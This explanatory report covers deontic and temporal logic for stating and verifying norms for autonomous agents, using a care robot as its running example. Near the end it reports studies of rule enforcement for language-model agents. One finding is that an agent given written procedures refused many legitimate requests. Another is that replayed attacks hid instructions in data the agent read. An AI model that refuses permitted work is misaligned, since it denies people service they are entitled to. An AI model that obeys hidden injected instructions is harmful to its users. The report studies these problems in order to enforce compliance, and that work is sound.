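# Expressing Normative Requirements for Autonomous Agents in Deontic and Temporal Logics

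## Norms, temporal formulas and abstraction

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, prohibition and permission. Temporal logic is the logic of how things change over time, and computer scientists use it to state what a program or machine does as it runs. Designers of robots and software agents need deontic logic to state what an agent must do, may do and must not do, and temporal logic to prove something about what it will in fact do. Deontic logic was developed mostly by philosophers and temporal logic mostly by people who verify hardware and software, and combining them takes some work.

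A norm makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted for an agent, and the agent may be able to break it. Natasha Alechina, Mehdi Dastani and Brian Logan, in their survey for the Journal of Applied Logics' *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2018), describe two ways of getting agents to keep to norms. A designer can regiment a norm, making violations impossible, for instance by building the norm into the agent's decision procedure or by undoing the effects of forbidden actions. Alternatively, the designer can leave violations possible and have the system respond to them with a fine or some other sanction. Regimentation takes away much of the agent's autonomy. Sanctions work only if the system can observe the violation.

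A care robot working in an elderly man's flat, for example, must call for help if he falls. It must not be in the bathroom while he is, and it may enter the kitchen.

### Standard deontic logic

O p means "it is obligatory that p", and P p means "it is permitted that p". Only O needs to be basic. Something is permitted when its negation is not obligatory (¬O¬p), and forbidden when its negation is obligatory (O¬p). O and P are duals, like "all" and "some". Under these definitions, the robot's permission to enter the kitchen is only the absence of an obligation to stay out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006) traces these definitions to Ockham and Leibniz, and treats them as natural but open to dispute.

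Standard deontic logic, the most studied system in the field, adds three principles to ordinary propositional logic:

- O(p → q) → (O p → O q). If a conditional is obligatory and its "if" part is obligatory, so is its "then" part.
- Whatever the logic proves is obligatory. Few people defend this on its merits; it is a convenience that puts the system among the well-understood modal logics.
- O p → P p. What is obligatory is permitted.

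The last of these is axiom D, O p → ¬O¬p, which rules out that p and its negation are both obligatory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as the "no conflicts" axiom, and its *Notes to Deontic Logic* add that modal logicians call the whole system D or KD. The axiom implies that if the robot must call for help, then it may. Suppose, however, that the care agency requires the robot to go to the man wherever he falls, the family has forbidden it to share the bathroom with him, and he falls in the bathroom. Writing both demands as obligations then produces a contradiction, from which everything follows, including that the robot must do any action we name. Designers of real rule sets run into such cases, so axiom D is a substantial assumption about how well the rules are drafted.

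Logicians interpret the system with possible worlds. They assign each world a set of acceptable worlds, in which everything obligatory at the first world holds. O p is true at a world if p holds in all of its acceptable worlds, and P p is true if p holds in at least one. The only condition is that every world has at least one acceptable world. Axiom D follows from this condition, because if p holds in all of a world's acceptable worlds, it holds in at least one.

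Standard deontic logic does not require every world to be acceptable to itself, so obligation differs from necessity. If p is necessarily true, then p is true, but the corresponding principle for obligation, O p → p, does not hold, because agents break their obligations. If the robot keeps vacuuming while the man is on the floor, "the robot calls for help" is obligatory but false. Nor does p being true imply that p is permitted. Even O(O p → p), "it ought to be that obligations are met", is not a theorem unless we add the condition that every acceptable world is acceptable to itself.

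This is a problem for anyone who wants to verify a robot, because we can't infer how the robot behaves from O p alone, or whether it ought to do p from the fact that it always does. Standard deontic logic also can't express when something should happen or who should do it. Logics of agency such as STIT, whose operator means that an agent "sees to it that" something holds, can express who acts, and temporal logic can express when.

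### Runs and temporal formulas

A transition system is a graph whose nodes are the states a system can be in and whose edges are the possible steps between them. Each state has a list of the basic propositions, or atoms, that are true there. For the care robot, a state might record where the robot is, where the man is, whether he has just fallen and whether the robot is placing a call. Every state has at least one outgoing edge, so a system that stops is usually modelled as repeating its last state for ever.

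A run is an infinite sequence of states that begins in an initial state and follows the edges: one complete history of the system. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a logic of single runs. Its formulas are true or false at a position on a run, and apart from the connectives of propositional logic it needs two operators:

- X φ ("next") holds at a position if φ holds at the following one.
- φ U ψ ("until") holds at a position if ψ holds there or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that, counting from the present one.

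F φ ("eventually") is short for "true U φ", and G φ ("always") is short for ¬F¬φ. A system satisfies an LTL formula if all of its runs satisfy it from their first state on. The atom *together* is true when the robot and the man are both in the bathroom. A robot that keeps the bathroom rule satisfies G ¬together. A robot that keeps the rule about falls satisfies G(fall → F call), which means that whenever the man falls, the robot calls at that point or later.

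Branching-time logics can compare the run a system is on with others it might have taken, which LTL cannot do. One such logic, CTL*, adds two quantifiers over runs. E φ holds at a point of a run if φ holds on some run with the same history up to that point, and A φ holds if φ holds on every such run. The formula EX kitchen ∧ EX ¬kitchen means that the robot is in the kitchen at the next step on one continuation and not on another, so it has a choice. An LTL formula φ, taken as a requirement on a whole system, is equivalent to the CTL* formula A φ. CTL is the part of CTL* in which a quantifier stands directly in front of every temporal operator, as in AG EF docked, which means "wherever the robot gets to, there is some way back to its charging dock". CTL is popular because a program known as a model checker can quickly decide whether a finite system satisfies a CTL formula, in time proportional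 to the size of the system and the length of the formula.

The most important class later in this report is the universal formulas, known as ACTL*. A formula is universal if it contains no E once all negations have been pushed inwards to the atoms. This step is needed because negating an A produces an E. For example, ¬AG p means that on some run p eventually fails.

### Safety and liveness

Requirements on runs also divide in a way that does not involve quantifiers. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions still in use. It defines a property as a set of infinite sequences of states, and a program has the property if all its runs belong to the set.

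A property P is a safety property if every run outside it has a finite beginning that cannot be extended to a run in P. Formally, if a run σ ∉ P, then there is an i such that σᵢβ ∉ P for every infinite continuation β, where σᵢ is the first i states of σ. Informally, some bad thing never happens, and if it does, one can identify when. The bathroom rule is a safety property because once the robot and the man are in the bathroom together, nothing the robot does afterwards can undo the violation.

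A property P is a liveness property if every finite beginning α has some infinite continuation β with αβ ∈ P. The rule about falls, G(fall → F call), fits this definition. However long the robot has left the man on the floor, it can still call and satisfy the rule, so no finite observation can show a violation. Few families would want the rule in this form. A designer can turn it into a safety property by adding a deadline of, say, ten steps, because the eleventh step without a call then shows that the robot has broken the rule.

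Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. "The robot stays beside the man until the nurse arrives", read as an LTL "until", combines a safety part (the robot does not leave before the nurse is there) with a liveness part (the nurse does arrive). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Given a property P, let S be the smallest safety property that contains it, and let L be the set of all runs except those that are in S but not in P. Then P is the intersection of S and L. To see that L is a liveness property, suppose that some finite beginning had no continuation in L. All its continuations would then lie in S and outside P. Deleting them from S would leave a smaller safety property that still contains P, which is impossible because S is the smallest.

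The distinction between safety and liveness matters because they require different proofs. To prove safety, one usually finds an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Proving liveness requires a quantity that decreases as the system works towards its goal and cannot decrease forever, such as the number of metres left to the telephone.

"Obligation" also has a technical meaning in temporal logic, separate from its deontic one. In *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, Manna and Pnueli (1990) sorted temporal properties into six classes and named one of them "obligation". It contains every property that can be built from safety properties with "and", "or" and "not". They chose the name because a typical member has the form "if this ever happens, then that happens at some time", which they read as a conditional obligation on the run. The two meanings differ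 even in the small example. The bathroom rule is a prohibition, but G ¬together is an "obligation" property, as all safety properties are. The rule about falls is an obligation in the deontic sense, but G(fall → F call) is outside the class because there may be infinitely many falls, each needing its own call. Manna and Pnueli put such formulas under "recurrence". Spot, a software library for temporal formulas, still labels members of the "obligation" class with the letter O, which is also the usual symbol for obligation in deontic logic. From here on, "obligation" has only its deontic sense.

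### Abstraction and the preservation theorem

Model checking is limited by the number of states in a system. Each additional variable multiplies that number, and a robot with continuous coordinates and a battery voltage has infinitely many states. The standard remedy is to check a simpler model instead of the real system. Clarke, Grumberg and Long (1994) set out much of the theory behind this in *Model Checking and Abstraction*, where they verified an arithmetic circuit with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states in about six and a half hours of computing time.

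The abstraction starts from a function h that maps each real state to an abstract one. Lecture slides from the Vienna Center for Logic and Algorithms, VCLA (2012), give simple examples, such as replacing an integer by its sign or by whether it is even or odd. For the robot, h might replace exact coordinates by the name of the room and the battery voltage by "low" or "enough". The abstract model must meet two conditions. If a real state is initial, its abstract counterpart must be initial, and if the real system can step from s to t, the abstract model must be able to step from h(s) to h(t). The abstract model may also have other initial states and steps. In practice it often does, because building the smallest model that meets the conditions can itself take too much computation. Clarke and colleagues instead compute a somewhat larger one directly from the program text.

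It follows that every run of the real system, translated state by state, is a run of the abstract model, but the abstract model can also have runs that the real system lacks. Suppose the bedroom and the kitchen open onto opposite ends of the hall. The real robot can step from the bedroom into the hall, and from somewhere in the hall into the kitchen, so the abstract model includes both steps. In the abstract model the robot can therefore get from the bedroom to the kitchen in two moves, while the real robot needs twenty. A model that has all the behaviour of the real system, and possibly some spurious behaviour, is an over-approximating abstraction.

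This is an instance of simulation. One model simulates another if there is a relation between their states such that related states agree on the atoms in question, every initial state of the simulated model is related to an initial state of the other, and from any two related states, the other model can match each step of the simulated model with a step of its own, ending in related states. The function h provides such a relation, so the abstract model simulates the original.

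If the abstract model over-approximates the real system, any universal formula that is true in the abstract model is also true in the real system. (Atoms need translating, so "the robot is in the hall" becomes "the robot is at one of the coordinates that h sends to *hall*".) Clarke and colleagues prove this by induction on the structure of the formula. Nearly every case is routine, and only the case for A uses the approximation. Suppose that A ψ holds at the abstract state h(s), and take any real run from s. Its translation is a run of the abstract model from h(s), so ψ holds on it, and by the induction hypothesis ψ holds on the real run too. The argument fails for E because the abstract run that makes E ψ true may be spurious. The theorem therefore doesn't cover AG EF docked, which contains E.

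Dams, Grumberg and Gerth, in *Generation of Reduced Models for Checking Fragments of CTL*, use the fact that two models simulate each other exactly when they satisfy the same universal CTL formulas. If the abstract model simulates the real system but not the reverse, a universal formula that holds in the abstract model also holds in the real system, but one that fails in the abstract model may not fail in the real system. Grumberg (2022), in *Abstractions and Reductions in Model Checking*, calls this one-way guarantee weak preservation and distinguishes it from strong preservation, under which failures also carry over. When a check fails under weak preservation, the usual response is to examine the abstract run that violates the formula and, if it is spurious, to refine the abstraction and check again.

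Over-approximation preserves liveness properties as well as the safety properties people usually associate with it, because the theorem applies to any LTL formula that holds on every run of the abstract model. For example, if the liveness property G(fall → F call) holds on all of these runs, it holds on all runs of the real robot. Clarke and colleagues proved a liveness property this way for a hardware array that sorts eight 16-bit numbers. For an arbitrary threshold c, their abstraction recorded only whether each number was below c. They showed on the abstract model that eventually all the numbers below c come before all the others, and that this remains so. Since this holds for every c, the array eventually sorts its input. The verification, including a check that no numbers get lost, took just under five minutes, while the unabstracted program was too large to check.

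Liveness proofs on abstract models nevertheless fail much more often than safety proofs, usually because of a spurious loop. *Transition Predicate Abstraction and Fair Termination* (Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2005) illustrates this with a program that counts a natural number y down to zero and stops. Suppose the abstraction records only whether y is "zero" or "positive". The step from 7 to 6 then becomes a step from "positive" to "positive", so the abstract model has a run that stays there for ever, although the real program always terminates. Splitting "positive" into finitely many finer classes does not help, because y can start arbitrarily high and a long enough countdown must visit some class twice. The same problem arises for the robot on its way to the telephone if the abstract model records only "not there yet" and "there".

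Podelski and Rybalchenko conclude that predicate abstraction, the technique of grouping states by which of a finite list of conditions they meet, is inherently limited to safety. This is too strong as a claim about every liveness property, and the sorting array is a counterexample. Their argument does show that finite abstractions fail where the wait for the good event has no upper bound. Such a failure leaves a true property unproved but never produces a false proof, so the theorem stands. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues are more careful in *Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive*, where they say that a liveness property can hold of an infinite-state system even though every finite predicate abstraction of the system contains a counterexample. Like Podelski and Rybalchenko, they restore the fact that something is decreasing, which the abstraction loses. Their algorithm searches for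 loops in the abstraction and tests whether the real system can repeat them forever. If it cannot, the algorithm excludes the loop by adding either a new condition on states or a decreasing quantity. On standard benchmarks it solves more problems than the best earlier method they compared it with, though on some inputs the search for a refinement fails and the algorithm never finishes.

Abstraction can be used to prove things about robots that are too complicated to examine directly, and it works with any requirement of the form "on every run, such and such". It is less clear that norms have this form. G ¬together describes a robot that stays out of the bathroom at the right times, but it leaves out that the robot *ought* to. The formula is equally true of a robot that has been given no rules and stays out only because it has no wheels. One common way to express norms in temporal formulas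 is to add a violation atom V, true exactly where the agent breaks a norm, so that compliance becomes the absence of V. That looks promising for the bathroom rule. It is less obvious how to handle the permission to enter the kitchen, which seems to be about what the robot could do and not about what it always does, or a rule for what the robot must do once it has broken another rule. It therefore remains to determine which norms a designer can put in a form that the theorem covers.

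## Stating an obligation as a condition on runs

The violation atom goes back to the 1950s, when Alan Ross Anderson and Stig Kanger independently defined obligation in terms of necessity. Their definitions made deontic logic a part of ordinary modal logic, the logic of "necessarily" (□) and "possibly" (◇).

### The Anderson-Kanger reduction

Kanger added a constant, d, to modal logic to stand for "all normative demands are met". He defined O p as □(d → p), so p is obligatory if meeting all the demands requires p. According to Smiley's *Relative necessity*, Anderson originally defined an action as obligatory if omitting it entails that a sanction applies, and forbidden if performing it does. With s for the sanction, O p is □(¬p → s). If s is true exactly where d is false, the two definitions of O p are equivalent, because each conditional is the contrapositive of the other.

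The only special axiom is ◇d, which means that it is possible to meet all the demands. Axiom D follows from it, because if p and ¬p were both obligatory, d would necessarily imply both and so could never be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kanger's system proves exactly the same formulas as standard deontic logic when O is the only modal operator. It also proves some formulas that standard deontic logic cannot express, such as O p → ◇p, "ought implies can".

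For a robot, V takes the place of s, and "necessarily" becomes "in every state the system can reach". The bathroom rule is then AG(together → V), and the robot complies on a run if G ¬V holds there. Norms can also conflict without producing a contradiction. When the man falls in the bathroom, the agency's rule and the family's rule clash, and V becomes true whether the robot goes in or stays out. A designer can look for such states by checking where EG ¬V fails, since EG ¬V is true where some continuation avoids V forever.

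### Counts-as rules

Someone still has to specify where V is true, usually with a counts-as rule of the form "φ counts as V in context C". Alechina, Dastani and Logan's survey in the Journal of Applied Logics gives the example of a library where having an overdue book counts as violation 1, and a second rule attaches a fine to that violation. Numbering the violations lets the designer see which norm the agent has broken and respond to each violation differently.

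Rules of the same form can define other terms that appear in norms. The philosopher John Searle distinguished brute facts, such as a man lying on the floor, from institutional facts, which exist because some rule creates them. A constitutive norm for the care robot might be that lying on the floor counts as a fall, except in the bedroom, where the man does his exercises. A program labels a state by starting with the state's brute facts and applying the rules until they add nothing new. V is then true exactly where some rule makes it true. Anderson's definition is looser, since it requires V wherever the agent breaks a norm but allows V elsewhere. Under that definition, a proof of G ¬V would still establish compliance, but the check might fail even though the agent broke no norm.

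A conditional obligation, "p is obligatory when q", needs the rule that q ∧ ¬p counts as a violation, V. G ¬V then becomes G ¬(q ∧ ¬p), which is equivalent to G(q → p). If the robot must keep its vacuum cleaner off while the man sleeps, the formula is G(asleep → ¬vacuuming). Neufeld, Bartocci and Ciabattoni, in *On Normative Reinforcement Learning via Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call such a formula a compliance specification, because it is true of exactly the runs that break no norm in the set. They add that G(q → p) only picks out the runs that comply and does not itself mean "p is obligatory when q". Any exception to the norm has to be written into the condition q. A permission cannot be violated, so it gives no condition for V.

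### Objections to the reduction

The constant d is hard to interpret. If it means that all obligations are fulfilled, Kanger's definition of obligation is circular. Anderson avoids the circularity by referring to sanctions, but it is doubtful that every obligation carries a penalty, since people can make binding promises that nobody will enforce. In *Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally*, Lokhorst (2006) collected the readings that logicians had offered, including "the good thing", "what morality requires" and "it is not the case that all hell breaks loose", and remarked that most of them sound like poetry.

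He then proved that the circular reading is correct in most systems of this kind. If the logic can quantify over propositions, d is equivalent to ∀p(O p → p), "every obligation is fulfilled". If d is true and p is obligatory, then p is true, because d implies it. Conversely, d is itself obligatory, since □(d → d) is trivially true, so if every obligation is fulfilled, d is true. Lokhorst also showed that in sufficiently strong systems one can start from O, define the constant in this way, and derive Anderson's definition as a theorem. The charge of circularity therefore succeeds against anyone who offers the reduction as an explanation of what obligation is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the reduction's formal usefulness does not depend on its providing such an explanation. A designer who defines V by counts-as rules avoids this circularity, because those rules start from brute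 facts about where the robot is and what it is doing.

A more serious difficulty for verification is that the reduction makes everything necessary obligatory. If □p is true, then so is □(d → p), whatever d is. A robot without wheels never enters the bathroom, so ¬together is obligatory for it even if nobody has given it any rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinism and Deontic Collapse in the Classic A-K-Framework* shows what follows if whatever is necessary is true and, as a determinist might assume, whatever is true is necessary. Then p and O p are equivalent. If p is true, it is necessary and hence obligatory. If p is obligatory but false, then ¬p is necessary and hence obligatory, which contradicts axiom D. Under these assumptions, everything the agent does is obligatory, and it never does anything wrong.

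This seems decisive against using the reduction to derive a robot's obligations from a model of its own behaviour. Many robots run deterministic programs, and in a fixed environment such a robot has only one run. But verification needs only V, not the operator O that Anderson and Kanger defined from it. The designer writes the counts-as rules first, and if the robot's only run breaks one of them, V is true on that run. The rules state what the robot ought to do, so a robot with no rules differs from one that obeys its rules, even if both satisfy the same temporal formulas.

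### Norms on states, actions and runs

Alechina, Dastani and Logan sort norms by what one has to look at to find a violation. For some norms, a single state is enough. Examples are a ban on more than eight people being in a lift and a requirement that a car have insurance. The bathroom rule is also of this kind. Other norms concern actions, which are steps from one state to the next. In their example, no more than three schoolchildren may enter a shop together, regardless of how many are already inside.

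Mistaking an action norm for a state norm leads to wrong verdicts. Neufeld and colleagues consider a car that must stop at a red light. When the car reaches the light, the labels of its current state don't yet show whether it stops, so a check on states alone finds a violation as soon as it arrives. The designer can instead attach V to steps, or record in each state the action that led to it. Either method makes the rule locally checkable again.

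The remaining norms are about order or timing, so checking them requires looking at a longer stretch of the run. Alechina, Dastani and Logan point out in *Reasoning about Normative Update* that there may be several ways to reach the same state, and the agent may have triggered the norm on only some of them, so the state itself cannot be called a violation. For example, if the robot is vacuuming and two minutes have passed since it last moved, whether it has done anything wrong depends on whether the man fell in the meantime.

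### An obligation with a deadline

The survey's standard form for such a norm is a conditional obligation (c, O(φ), δ, san), with a condition c, a content O(φ), a deadline δ and a sanction san. The obligation comes into force in a state where c is true and stays in force even if c later becomes false. The agent meets it by reaching a φ-state no later than a δ-state, and violates it by reaching a δ-state first. Once met or violated, the obligation lapses unless c triggers it again. An example for the robot is (fall, O(call), timeout, report), where *timeout* becomes true two minutes after a fall and *report* means that the agency files an incident report.

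Two temporal operators about the past make it possible to write down the violation. X⁻¹ α ("previously") holds if there was a previous state and α held there. α S β ("since") holds if β held at some point up to now and α has held at every later point, including the present one. A state violates the obligation if the following formula holds there:

δ ∧ ¬φ ∧ ((X⁻¹(¬φ ∧ ¬δ) S (c ∧ ¬φ ∧ ¬δ)) ∨ c)

The deadline has arrived, the agent is not doing what it should, and one of two further things is true. Either the condition triggered the obligation at some earlier point and neither the content nor the deadline has occurred between then and now, or the condition is true only now, at the deadline itself. Here is a run on which the man falls and the robot calls too late:

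| Position | Atoms true | "Since" part | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | false | no |
| 1 | fall | true | no |
| 2 | none | true | no |
| 3 | timeout | true | yes |
| 4 | call | false | no |

At position 1 the man has fallen and there is neither a call nor a timeout, so the right-hand side of "since" holds and the obligation is in force. There is no violation yet because there has been no timeout. At positions 2 and 3, the operator X⁻¹ refers to the previous position, where there was neither a call nor a timeout, so the "since" part stays true. At position 3 *timeout* is also true and *call* is false, so the whole formula holds and the agency files its report. At position 4 the robot calls. The "since" part is now false because *timeout* was true at position 3, so the obligation has lapsed. Had the robot called at position 2, the "since" part would have been false at position 3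 and there would have been no violation.

The X⁻¹ is easy to overlook but necessary. *Reasoning about Normative Update*, which the same three authors published five years before the survey, omits it from the formula. Without X⁻¹, "since" requires ¬δ to hold in the present state, while the formula begins by requiring δ, so it detects only violations where the condition is true at the deadline itself and would miss the one at position 3.

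Prohibitions work similarly, except that the formula starts with φ ∧ ¬δ, because the agent violates a prohibition by doing the forbidden thing before the deadline. A designer has to choose the condition carefully, because it can affect the number of violations. Suppose the robot must not film the man from the time he undresses until he is dressed, and it films him for a hundred steps. If the condition is the event of undressing, there is one violation, because the prohibition lapses after the first. There are a hundred if the condition is the state of being undressed, which triggers the prohibition again at every step.

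The operators in these formulas refer only to the present or the past, so whether a state is a violation depends only on the run up to and including that state. If a run contains a violation at position i, then so does every run that starts with the same i + 1 states. Compliance, the absence of any violation, is therefore a safety property.

To check the property, one adds a monitor to the model. For the rule about falls, the monitor needs one bit of memory, which is on while an obligation is pending. If the bit is on or the man has just fallen, then V is true when there is a timeout and no call, and the bit is on at the next step when there is neither a timeout nor a call. When the model checker runs the robot and the monitor side by side, a norm about runs becomes a norm about states of the combined system, and G ¬V is an ordinary invariant.

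The monitor's own bit at most doubles the number of states, but the timers can increase it much more. *Collective Imperatives and Deadlines* (Gasparini, Norman and colleagues, 2015) models a coastguard whose drones, helicopters and boats must intercept any unauthorised boat within three time steps. Each pending obligation has its own timer, because a clock that counted up for ever would make the model infinite. With three coastguard agents and two intruders, the model checker explored 870,165 states in 25 hours. Cutting the deadlines from three steps to one reduced this to 75,245 states and 16 minutes.

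### Obligations to maintain and obligations to achieve

The coastguard's duty to intercept is an achievement obligation, which requires an agent to do something once, by some time. Its duty to have someone watching the area at every moment is a maintenance obligation, which requires a condition to hold throughout. A single moment of failure violates a maintenance obligation, so the right compliance formula is G(q → p), which is always a safety property.

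Confusing an achievement obligation with a standing requirement is a common way to get a norm wrong. Gasparini and colleagues tried to require that one and only one agent intercept a boat by writing an achievement obligation with the content "exactly one agent is intercepting". Their model checker found a run on which a drone started intercepting and a helicopter joined it later without any violation, because the drone had already met the obligation. They needed an achievement obligation to have someone intercept the boat, together with a standing prohibition on more than one agent doing so.

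They also describe duties with a deadline as liveness properties, although a fixed deadline makes them safety properties. If there is no deadline and δ is replaced by "false", the violation formula is false everywhere because it begins with δ, so G ¬V holds even on a run where the man falls and the robot never calls. The correct compliance formula without a deadline is the liveness property G(fall → F call), which no finite run violates. A finite run can't establish that the robot has complied either, since the man may fall again. One could define V as "he has fallen and the robot will never call", but no monitor could ever tell that V is true.

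Enforcing the norm raises the same difficulty. *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* (Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, 2015) studies guards, which look at the run so far and decide which next states to allow. A guard enforces a norm perfectly if the runs it allows are exactly the compliant ones. One of the paper's examples, adapted to the robot, has two states, "waiting" and "calling". The robot can wait for any number of steps before it calls, and the norm is F call. A guard that makes the robot call at once enforces the norm, but not perfectly, because it rules out compliant runs on which the robot waits first. If the guard instead always allows another step of waiting, it also allows the robot to wait for ever. Any guard that enforces the norm must therefore stop the waiting at some point, which in effect imposes a deadline that the norm does not contain.

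Guards can enforce safety norms perfectly if they look far enough ahead. Suppose a passage too narrow for the robot to turn around in leads only to the bathroom, where the man is taking a long bath. The guard has to keep the robot out of the passage, even though being there breaks no rule. Alechina and colleagues show that for some norms the guard must look ahead as far as the longest path through the model that visits no state twice.

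### Preventing violations and sanctioning them

A guard of this kind regiments a norm. *Reasoning about Normative Update* distinguishes regimentation, which removes every run that contains a violation, from sanctioning, which keeps all the runs and adds a sanction atom to each state where a violation occurs. Under regimentation, G ¬V is true by construction, so the designer has to check whether any runs are left and whether the robot can still do its job on them. Under sanctioning, G ¬V may well be false, and the designer may instead want to show that the agent can reach its goal without incurring any sanctions, or that it cannot reach some bad state without incurring a certain number of them. For a single agent, checking such properties is PSPACE-complete, so the worst cases are intractable in practice.

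Developers have begun to regiment temporal rules for language-model agents, which act by calling software tools. In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested customer-service agents under rules such as "identify the customer before opening an order". This rule is a condition on the past, so their system can check it before each tool call and make the model generate a different call if the proposed one would break the rule. Compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. More surprisingly, the agents also completed more of their tasks, with completion rising from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.

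*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) also handles obligations to do something later. Its system, ContrAgent, translates each rule into an automaton that reads the agent's tool calls one by one and blocks any call that would make a violation permanent. If a rule requires a certain call immediately after a trigger, ContrAgent blocks every other call until the agent makes the required one. With a rule of the form G(trigger → F response), such as sending a confirmation at some point after each refund, no call can make a violation permanent, so ContrAgent blocks nothing. Instead, it keeps the obligation pending, reminds the agent at the end of the session, and records a violation if the response still doesn't come. It can do this because its runs are finite, so the end of the session serves as a deadline.

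Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on simulated service desks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent. Without any rules, the agent completed 91% of the tasks that the written procedures allowed and refused only 32% of those they forbade. Putting the procedures into the prompt raised the refusal rate to 94% but lowered the completion rate to 64%, because the agent refused many legitimate requests. With ContrAgent, the completion rate was 90% and the refusal rate was 98%. However, the method is limited to what shows up in tool calls. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks in which instructions were hidden in the data an agent was reading, 82% of the attacks that ContrAgent missed involved no malicious tool call.

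## Permissions and the dispute over temporal logic

Permissions make up a large part of most rulebooks, but the violation atom V gives no direct way to express them because an agent cannot violate a permission. The best-known objection to expressing norms in temporal logic starts from this limitation. Judging the objection requires distinguishing several meanings of "the robot may enter the kitchen".

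### Weak and strong permission

An action is weakly permitted if the rulebook does not forbid it, and strongly permitted if the rulebook explicitly permits it. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) illustrates the difference with rules that explicitly permit people to have a cat or not, but do not mention bobcats. Cats are strongly permitted and bobcats only weakly. Standard deontic logic does not distinguish the two, because P p is true if p holds in at least one acceptable world.

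Even without an explicit permission to enter the kitchen, the care robot would have a weak permission to do so as long as no rule prohibited it. An explicit permission adds something when it makes an exception to a prohibition. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012), in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, give the example of an Australian statute that forbids people to engage in credit activities but exempts licence holders. They add that an explicit permission can also block later prohibitions. If the family decides next year to keep the robot out of every room with an open flame, the explicit permission is a reason to still let it into the kitchen, whereas the absence of a prohibition in the old rules would not be.

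Weak permissions can also arise by accident. Governatori and colleagues use defeasible logic, in which a rule's conclusion holds unless a conflicting rule overrides it. In one of their examples, one rule forbids vehicles to enter a park, another obliges them to enter in an emergency, and nobody has specified which rule is stronger. The logic then derives neither the prohibition nor the obligation, so entering and staying out are both weakly permitted. Similarly, when the man falls in the bathroom and the agency's rule clashes with the family's, the care robot has weak permission both to go in and to leave him on the floor, without a contradiction or an unavoidable violation. A designer would be wrong to assume that someone had decided to allow the robot to leave him there, because the permission exists only because the rules don't resolve the conflict.

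Strong permissions need their own kind of rule. Suppose drivers must not make U-turns at traffic lights except where a sign allows it. If the designer writes the exception as a higher-priority obligation to make a U-turn where there is a sign, every driver who reaches the sign must make one. Governatori and colleagues instead use rules that block a prohibition without requiring the prohibited act.

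*Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) adopts as an axiom the seemingly natural principle that whatever is strongly permitted is also weakly permitted, on the ground that when an explicit permission applies, no prohibition of the same thing has prevailed over it. The axiom therefore assumes that conflicts between permissions and prohibitions have already been resolved. *Permission in a Kelsenian Perspective*, by Ciabattoni, Parent and Sartor, leaves such conflicts in place, so a park's rules can forbid dogs and also permit dogs on a leash. Two conflicting obligations make a violation unavoidable, but a visitor to this park can obey all the rules by leaving the dog at home.

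A permission requires nothing of the person who holds it, so that person cannot violate it. A visitor who is permitted to bring a dog complies whether or not they bring it. Neufeld and colleagues define violation so that no state violates "p is not obligatory when q", and every run therefore complies with every permission.

Other people can still wrong the holder of a permission, for instance by locking the kitchen door. Governatori and colleagues describe a right as one party's permission that creates an obligation for another party, and Ciabattoni and colleagues treat an authority's approval of an action as a commitment not to punish it. In both cases, the obligation that may be broken belongs to another agent, either the person with the key or the authority. A designer can express it with V in the usual way, as a norm for that agent.

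Ordered lists of norms show the same difference. A contract may oblige a customer to pay within seven days or, failing that, to pay with 5% interest. The second obligation takes effect when the customer violates the first. Governatori and colleagues also allow lists of permissions, such as a copyright owner's entitlement under US law to actual damages or, instead, to statutory damages. An owner who does not claim actual damages has violated nothing, so failing to use the first permission can't activate the second. In their logic, the second permission takes effect if the rules forbid the first option.

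### Permissions and open options

"The robot may enter the kitchen" can also mean that, from its current state, some run takes the robot into the kitchen without any violation. This differs from what the rulebook permits. The family's explicit permission is useless if the only way to the kitchen leads through a room the robot must not enter. Conversely, the robot may be able to roll without a violation onto a balcony that nobody thought of when writing the rules.

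The Anderson-Kanger reduction makes permission depend on possibility. Since P p is ¬O¬p, and O¬p is □(p → V), P p becomes ◇(p ∧ ¬V), meaning that p is possible without a violation. If "possibly" means "in some state the system can reach", the permission to enter the kitchen is EF(kitchen ∧ ¬V). A robot without wheels then has no permission to enter the kitchen, whatever the family has written. This is the counterpart of the earlier result that everything necessary is obligatory.

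As a claim about open options, the formula is also too weak. It is true if the robot can reach the kitchen only by committing a violation on the way. A better version is

E(¬V U (kitchen ∧ EG ¬V)).

This means that, from the current state, the robot can reach the kitchen without a violation and then continue forever without one. The formula is in CTL, so a model checker can decide it quickly. If the robot must keep this option, the designer can require the formula to hold in every reachable state that is not itself a violation.

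No LTL formula can express such a claim, because none is true of exactly those systems that leave a given option open. A robot might have two runs, one on which it goes into the kitchen and one on which it stays in the hall. If the first run is blocked, the robot can no longer go into the kitchen. But any LTL formula that was true of the robot is still true of it, because there are fewer runs to check.

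An LTL model checker can still help. The designer uses it to check whether every run either stays out of the kitchen or contains a violation, G ¬kitchen ∨ F V. The designer wants this check to fail, because the counterexample is then a run on which the robot enters the kitchen without breaking a rule. This method works for options available at the start of a run, but not for an option that must stay open throughout, because that claim nests the path quantifier E inside A.

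*A temporal logic of normative systems* (Ågotnes, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2009) develops Normative Temporal Logic from CTL and builds the branching reading into the logic's operators. It replaces "on every run" with "it is obligatory in the normative system η that", and "on some run" with "it is permissible in η that". Because each operator names a normative system, a designer can compare what the agency's rules and the family's rules permit the same robot to do. All these permission formulas contain an E or its equivalent, so the preservation theorem for abstractions does not cover them.

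### The privacy act

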